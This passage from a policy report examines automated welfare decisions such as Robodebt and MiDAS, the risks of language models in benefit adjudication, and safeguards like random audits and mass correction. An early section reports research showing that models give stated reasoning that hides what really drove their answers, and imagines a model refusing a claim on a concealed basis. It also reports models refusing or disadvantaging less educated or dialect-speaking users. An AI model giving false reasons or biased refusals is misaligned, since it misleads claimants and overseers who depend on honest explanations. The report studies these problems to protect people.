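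A decision-maker like that would protect claimants whom an official might dislike. But it might not have helped the Dutch parents, who needed someone to depart from a harsh precedent. This evidence comes from only one case and one old model, and an agency could instruct a newer model to consider hardship. The agency would then be deciding how much leniency to allow in all cases, as the Dutch cabinet did when it refused a hardship clause.

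### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

A model can produce a clear explanation that leaves out what actually led to its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers examined 426 explanations for such answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

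Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

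Suppose a model refuses someone's benefit because of their postcode, but writes that their account of losing a job was inconsistent. The person could spend weeks getting a letter from the employer, and the model could then refuse again, giving another plausible reason. European law gives people a right to an explanation, but one like this would not tell them what to contest.

Officials, like models, can give reasons that are not their real ones, and researchers cannot rerun an official's decision with one fact changed, as they can with a model. The danger that false reasons will mislead an appeal depends on the type of appeal. In a merits review, a tribunal can reexamine the evidence and ignore the model's reasons. A court that mainly checks whether the reasons are lawful is easier to mislead. The scandals involved a simpler failure to explain, since Robodebt's letters did not explain the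 averaging at all.

### The same error in every office

Robodebt and MiDAS show that one bad rule can produce the same error in a large number of cases. A widely used language model could do this too, but its errors might be harder to recognise. Robodebt's averaging-based debts all had the same flaw, so a lawyer who understood it in one case could recognise it in the others. A model might repeatedly misread a particular kind of medical letter but give a different explanation in each decision.

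Using the same model for appeals would make wrong decisions harder to correct. Suppose 100 people receive a wrong decision and all of them appeal. If reviewers make mistakes in 10% of cases, and those mistakes are unrelated to the original ones, they correct about 90 of the decisions. If the same model reads the same files again, it could repeat all 100 mistakes.

Buying a second model from another company would help less than expected. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

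Using many different models also has drawbacks. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that each company in the Medicare pilot uses its own secret algorithm, and that a lobbyist worried patients in different states would get inconsistent results. A shared model at least treats similar people alike, and an agency that finds an error can correct it everywhere.

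### Dialect, spelling and signs of poverty

Unlike a program that divides income by 26, a language model reads the claimant's own words, so its judgment can depend on how well the claimant writes. Several experiments have found that wording affects the result even when the facts are the same.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave five models statements in either African American English or standard American English and asked them to judge imaginary defendants from these statements alone. The models convicted about 69% of the speakers of African American English and 62% of the others. The test isolates the effect of dialect, though no court would decide a case this way.

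The way a person writes can also affect a model's judgment. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for instance by adding typing errors or uncertain language. The changes made four models 7–9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. A claimant who writes in a second language, or on a cracked phone, could be at a similar disadvantage.

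Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested the effect of income directly in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025). They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, changing only the description of the patient. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and often suggested basic tests or none for poorer ones. They also sent homeless patients to urgent care more often, so the bias did not always mean less care.

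The Dutch scandal showed that a risk model can single out poor families, because the model used their income directly. It provides no evidence about how a model responds to dialect or spelling. The experiments suggest that a language model could pick up signs of poverty from a letter even if the agency removed income from the file, but they did not test benefit decisions or the latest models. Officials may also react badly to a poorly written letter, so a fair comparison should account for their bias as well as the model's.

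### Software that changes before the appeal

Robodebt's arithmetic gave the same answer when repeated years later, but a language model might not, because companies regularly update and retire their models. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, although both were called GPT-4.

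A claimant who appeals after six months may therefore be arguing about software the agency no longer uses. If the agency runs the new version and gets a different answer, neither side can easily tell which answer is wrong. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions retrains its advances model as routine maintenance and keeps the version secret, so someone refused an advance could not find out which version had flagged them.

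Updates can also help claimants. The department says it retrains the model when a fairness check finds differences between groups, and Nevada should replace any version that cites the wrong law. An agency could store old versions for appeals, but only if its supplier allowed it. None of the three scandals resulted from a change of this kind, so this problem is a prediction.

### What better models could do for claimants

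A current model would probably have prevented some of the worst errors in Michigan. MiDAS issued a fraud finding against Nathan Gazza because it could not read his fax. A language model can read a scanned form in seconds. It could also have flagged that a former employee was unlikely to have earned wages after their last day at work. Agencies averaged income mainly to save the time officials would spend reading whole files, so they have less excuse to do it if a model can read those files quickly.

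This would not have been enough in Australia, where officials chose income averaging despite legal advice and their own tests. They could have instructed a better model to average too, so cheap and accurate investigations only help if the agency wants accurate answers.

The same software could look for people the state owes money. Checks on Dutch childcare applications sometimes led officials to increase the benefit, even though nobody was looking for underpayments. The Australian pilot had a related aim, to identify people who probably owed nothing. Faster rulings would also help. Nevada had more than 10,000 appeals waiting in the summer of 2024, and people without wages cannot easily wait months.

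Claimants can use AI themselves. A model can translate a letter, explain a calculation, list the missing documents and draft an appeal at any time of day, at little or no cost. Outside welfare law, Hsu's *For those with criminal records, AI is breaking down barriers to employment* (2026) reports that an app that uses AI is helping Americans clear their criminal records at an unprecedented pace. Those people were already eligible, but many had not got through the procedure. In Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim's *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2024), about 90% of the legal aid workers given AI tools reported being more productive, but the study did not measure whether their clients won more cases.

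The people who most need this help may get worse answers. In a 2024 experiment, Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara gave models descriptions of the people asking questions. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from users described as less educated and not native speakers of English, compared with 3.6% when it had no description. AI also can't help someone who never received the letter.

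### How agencies might respond to more appeals

If AI helped many more people to appeal, false demands could stop paying for themselves. But agencies could use AI too, to make each contest cheaper. The table applies this to the earlier invented example, in which software issues false demands for $2,000:

| Share of people who contest | Agency's cost per contest | Agency's result per false demand |
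|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3,000 | Gains $657 |
| 25% | $3,000 | Loses $115 |
| 25% | $300 | Gains $560 |

In the last row, five times as many people clear their names, but the agency still profits from those who don't, so it has little more reason to be careful than it had at the start. Nevada's tool is a real attempt to make appeals cheaper to decide, though the department's stated aim was to get correct decisions to claimants sooner.

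Medicare shows what can happen when an agency does not keep up with appeals. According to DLA Piper, auditors paid a share of what they recovered caused so many refusals that a large backlog of appeals built up. In 2013 the office that hears these appeals stopped assigning judges to most new ones from hospitals and doctors. The next year the government offered hospitals 68% of the value of certain disputed claims if they dropped their appeals. Patients' own appeals got priority, and large hospitals could afford to wait or bargain. Someone contesting a benefit debt usually can't, particularly if the agency is taking money from their wages in the meantime.

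## What safeguards can work when the people affected cannot appeal?

Safeguards can protect people who cannot appeal only if they work without anyone having to complain. The two with the best evidence are checks on a random sample of decisions and a duty to correct every case affected by a known mistake. Most of the others are sensible, but governments have barely tested them.

### Who cannot appeal?

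Some people don't know there is anything to appeal against. In 2022, without notice or explanation, refugees in Australia began losing Special Benefit, a last-resort payment for people with less than $5,000. The benefits agency's software stopped paying on each visa's original expiry date, although the law treats a visa as valid while the government processes a renewal. Some refugees could not afford food or medicine. Even after the agency found the mistake, it made the refugees apply again, as Sarah Sacher and Edward Santow recount in a 2025 submission to the Attorney-General's Department.

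Some people know about a decision but can find nobody with the power to change it. Australia uses a scoring tool, the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, to decide how much help an unemployed person gets with finding work. Carney notes that the tribunal cannot review the tool's result, that the tool's method is secret, and that no data exist on its accuracy.

People may also have missed the deadline or lost the evidence. In 2024 the Australian tax office sent up to 200,000 automated letters about old tax debts, and later apologised. Many of the debts were older than the five years that people have to keep records. Some people are also too ill, poor or frightened to start a dispute with the agency that pays them.

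### Why a low number of appeals can mislead

Suppose an agency makes 40,000 decisions and 34,000 are wrong, which is close to what Michigan found when it reviewed the fraud cases its computer had decided alone. Suppose also that 3% of the people wronged appeal, and that they all win:

- reversals on appeal: 3% of 34,000 = 1,020
- apparent error rate: 1,020 ÷ 40,000 = 2.6%
- true error rate: 34,000 ÷ 40,000 = 85%

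An investigator who picked 20 cases at random and worked out the correct answer in each would find about 17 wrong decisions, and the chance of finding fewer than ten is about one in 26,000. Managers who looked only at appeals would think the system was right more than 97% of the time.

Agencies also look harder for some mistakes than for others. The American law professor Danielle Citron, who in 2008 proposed protections she called "technological due process", used the US no-fly list as an example. Officials would probably examine the software if a terrorist boarded a plane, but probably not if it flagged a four-year-old. Similarly, auditors and ministers press benefit agencies about money paid to cheats, but people wrongly accused of cheating usually have to speak up for themselves.

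### Checking a random sample

In a random audit, an outside body picks decisions by chance, gathers the evidence the agency should have had, and decides each case again. The sample can be quite small. If *p* is the true error rate and *n* the number of cases checked, the audit's result will fall within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) of the true rate about 95% of the time. For a system that is wrong 10% of the time and a sample of 300, that margin is 3.4 percentage points, so the auditor would normally report an error rate between about 7% and 13%. The margin is almost the same whether the agency has made 40,000 decisions or four million.

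If each investigation costs $700, the hypothetical figure used earlier, checking 300 cases would cost $210,000. That is about 12 cents for every $1,000 the Australian government unlawfully demanded through Robodebt.

A sample of this size can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one person in 100, about one sample in 20 will include nobody affected by it. If 2% of claimants are homeless, the sample will include only about six homeless people, so an auditor worried about them would have to draw an extra sample from that group.

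American states already check unemployment benefits this way. Under a federal programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement, state staff reinvestigate random samples of paid and refused claims. Michigan took part while it was using MiDAS, but the programme focused on whether payments and refusals were correct, not on fraud findings about old claims.

The result of an audit also depends on what the auditor counts as correct. If an auditor had checked only whether Robodebt's software divided income properly, nearly every debt would have passed. To identify the wrong debts, the auditor would have had to find out what people earned each fortnight. Human Services had made a similar comparison before the launch and gone ahead anyway, but a result published by an outside auditor would have been harder to ignore.

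### Making the agency prove the debt

An agency that bears the burden of proof needs evidence before it demands money. The software can enforce this by blocking any demand unless the file contains pay records for the weeks in question. If the person doesn't reply to a request for these records, an official asks the employer. Australia broadly worked this way before Robodebt.

Sacher and Santow would add a rule that people are not responsible for errors caused by an automated system, even if they confirmed incorrect information that the government had shown them. Such a rule would have protected people who confirmed their yearly income without knowing that the department would average it.

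The main objection is that some real debts would go uncollected. In the invented example from the start of this report, the software flags 1,800 people who owe money and 4,900 who don't, and 2,940 of the innocent people end up in debt because they don't reply. Suppose every demand is for $2,000 and the agency cannot find proof of one real debt in five:

- real debts lost: 360 × $2,000 = $720,000
- false debts avoided: 2,940 × $2,000 = $5.88 million

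However, investigating all 6,700 people at $700 each would cost $4.69 million and prove debts of only $2.88 million. The agency would do better to investigate only the most suspicious cases, as Australia did before Robodebt. It would recover less money, but much of what it appears to save by skipping investigations comes from people who owe nothing.

Old debts are particularly hard to prove or disprove. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended restoring the six-year limit on recovering debts from benefit recipients, because it saw no reason to treat them differently from other debtors. Such a limit would not have helped in Michigan, where MiDAS searched back only six years.

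### Waiting until someone answers

Suspensive effect normally begins when a person lodges a challenge, so it does not help someone who never received the letter. A stronger version would stop the agency from collecting until it confirmed it had reached the person, which would have protected Deanna Amato's tax refund.

Some debtors would avoid contact to escape paying. The law could therefore let an agency ask a tribunal for permission to collect if it had proof of the debt and had tried several ways of reaching the person. The delay would still cost the agency some money, because some people would spend what they owed or move abroad.

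Under American law, if a credit card customer disputes a charge in writing within 60 days, the card company generally cannot collect the disputed sum until it has investigated, which it must do within 90 days. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions and consider this law as one model. They divide systems for contesting decisions into four types, by whether the systems use fixed rules or flexible standards and whether they set out only a procedure or also give people substantive rights.

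The proposal would give people a better way to challenge a decision, but they would still have to start the process themselves, so the pause has to be automatic for people who can't.

### Starting small, with a limit that stops the system

An agency can introduce software to a few thousand people first, audit a sample of the decisions, and stop if the errors exceed a limit it set in advance. Suppose it checks 300 decisions and must stop if more than 15 (5%) are wrong. A system with a true error rate of 10% would have less than a 1 in 300 chance of passing, while one with a rate of 2% would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stopped unnecessarily.

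A pilot is much less useful if officials can carry on whatever the results, as they could with Robodebt, which had pilots and a limited release. Amsterdam, by contrast, abandoned its fraud model after a disappointing three-month trial.

Carney notes that governments rarely reveal a large savings measure before the budget, so people outside government cannot comment until ministers are already counting on the money. He suggests introducing such measures as trials that the government can still change, though the finance department would have to accept that the savings might shrink.

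Australia has also paused parts of a system that was already running, the targeted compliance framework, which automatically penalises people on unemployment benefits who don't meet requirements such as looking for work. Carney writes that the framework had been unlawful since April 2022 and that the department acted very late. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported that some of the harshest penalties would resume in late October 2026, more than two years after the suspensions began. Welfare advocates complained that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions. So an agency also needs a test for restarting a system, such as an outside audit that finds fewer errors than the limit allows.

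### Correcting everyone affected by the same mistake

If one debt in 2,000 reaches a tribunal, as Carney estimates for Robodebt, then 20,000 debts with the same flaw will lead to about ten hearings. Ten wins would normally correct only ten debts, but if the agency had to correct every similar case, the first win would correct all 20,000.

This can also justify spending more on a single appeal. Citron argues that American courts overestimate the cost of examining software because they weigh it against the benefit to one person. If an expert charges $50,000 to find the fault behind a $2,000 debt, and the same fault affected 100,000 people, the cost is 50 cents per person. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* also argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run.

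The best evidence comes from Michigan. The agency's final review overturned most of the fraud findings that had not already ended in an appeal, but only after people had sued.

Agencies may not notify everyone affected by an error unless the law requires it. In 2023 Australia's ombudsman reported that computer faults had caused errors in up to 47,488 child support assessments. Services Australia planned to notify only two-thirds of those affected and to review other assessments if people questioned them. The ombudsman objected that people who did not know about the fault had no reason to question their assessments. Sacher and Santow want the law to require agencies to notify everyone affected.

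Australia's new tribunal, which opened in 2024, can refer a recurring problem to ministers, agency heads and the Administrative Review Council, which can investigate it. Agencies have three months to report what they have done. The first referral concerned people whose pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights. Services Australia's computers had assigned their earnings to the wrong fortnights, which made at least 100,000 payments too high or too low. The government paused debt recovery fairly quickly, but the council decided against an inquiry. Parliament eventually changed the law retrospectively and set up a compensation scheme that Carney calls arbitrary.

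The British government refused to change Universal Credit after similar findings, partly because it thought rebuilding the system would cost too much. Agencies may therefore be most reluctant to correct the mistakes that affect the most people.

### An advocate who can bring test cases

A public advocate would be an office with its own lawyers and the right to sue over a whole system. The government ended Madeleine Masterton's challenge to Robodebt by cancelling her debt, but it could not end an advocate's case by cancelling one person's debt. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several versions of a related safeguard, a right for groups to contest AI systems.

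The SyRI case shows that organisations can win this kind of challenge, but they had to find the money and lawyers themselves. Legal aid lawyers can also bring test cases, but Carney warns that no law guarantees them enough funding for public interest cases or stops a future government from barring them from taking such cases. A public advocate would need protection against both underfunding and a ban of this kind.

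An advocate can also lose. Before 2019, an advocate challenging the Dutch all-or-nothing rule would have faced a high court that agreed with the benefits office, and another defeat might have strengthened the precedent against parents.

### Making false demands expensive

Governments could also make an agency pay a fixed sum to everyone from whom it wrongly demanded money, without requiring proof that officials were careless. In the earlier invented example, the agency gains $657 from each false demand that software issues, and 5% of people contest. To cancel the agency's gain, the payment would have to be $13,140 each if only those who contested received it, but $657 each if an audit led to compensation for everyone.

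There is no good evidence that the prospect of paying for mistakes makes agencies more careful. That prospect might also encourage managers to hide mistakes, so this safeguard depends on auditors who can gather their own evidence.

### Who would do the checking?

The Robodebt royal commission recommended a monitoring body that would examine the technology behind automated decisions and check for unfairness, bias and systems that people find hard to use. In 2023 the government promised "appropriate oversight", which might include a new body or more powers for an existing one, according to ACS's *Govt commits to automation overhaul after Robodebt*. Carney found in 2026 that this had not happened. Australia set up an AI Safety Institute that year, but its enforcement powers are unclear.

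Carney favours a design by the legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng, in which one body reviews individual cases and continually monitors the systems. Chaney (2026), in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, also considers independent oversight one of the most important safeguards, because somebody has to make sure agencies follow the rules. She would require the most testing for high-risk systems. Carney objects to sorting welfare decisions by risk. The overlapping pay periods caused errors that looked small each fortnight, so officials could have rated the system low risk while the errors added up.

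More safeguards could mean longer waits. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have already drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Chaney accepts that a right to review could produce a surge in requests, and would exclude some low-risk decisions. An audit avoids this problem because a sample of 300 does not grow with the number of complaints. Agencies can also let software approve payments quickly and keep the slower checks for refusals and debts. Sacher and Santow, who generally oppose automating discretion, would consider it for emergency payments after a disaster if the system favoured paying people.

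Audits can also become routine, with staff ticking off documents instead of investigating. Carney thinks it takes "heroic optimism" to expect departments to correct themselves, and that an outside audit office should check them regularly. Citron suggests that independent policy experts write difficult test cases and run them through the software before launch, during its introduction and after every change in policy. The experts would keep changing the cases so that suppliers couldn't prepare for them. An oversight body could test the auditors by including decisions it knows are wrong among those they review and counting how many they catch.

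According to an article excerpted by The Living Library, scholars have been proposing ways to hold these systems accountable since the 1990s, but the same failures persist and some have become worse. A 2025 Australian law gives the ombudsman more access to records and requires agency heads and their staff to help the ombudsman. Even strong legal powers may not be enough, because the ombudsman's office left some of the powers it already had unused during Robodebt.

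### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

| Safeguard | Evidence so far | Which scandals it might have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random outside audits | Good evidence that they measure errors, weaker evidence that agencies act on the results | Robodebt and MiDAS, within months |
| Burden of proof on the agency | Australia's older process, but no controlled comparison | Robodebt and MiDAS; in the Netherlands, mainly the gross-negligence labels |
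| No collection until the agency reaches the person | Proposal only; ordinary pauses during disputes already exist | None, but it would have reduced the harm in Australia and Michigan |
| Staged introduction with an error limit | Amsterdam's trial, which the city chose to end | Robodebt and MiDAS |
| Correction of all similar cases | Michigan's mass review; mixed results in Australia | MiDAS from 2014 and Robodebt from 2017, after rulings against them |
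| Public advocate | Organisations have won similar cases; the office itself is a proposal | Robodebt and perhaps MiDAS |
| Automatic liability for false demands | Proposal only | Unclear |

The Dutch scandal is the hardest for an auditor to catch, because the highest administrative court then interpreted the law as allowing a demand for €12,000 over a missing €300. An auditor who checked only whether officials had followed the law would have approved that demand. The auditor would also have to compare the size of each demand with the fault behind it, and report the worst cases to parliament even if they were lawful.
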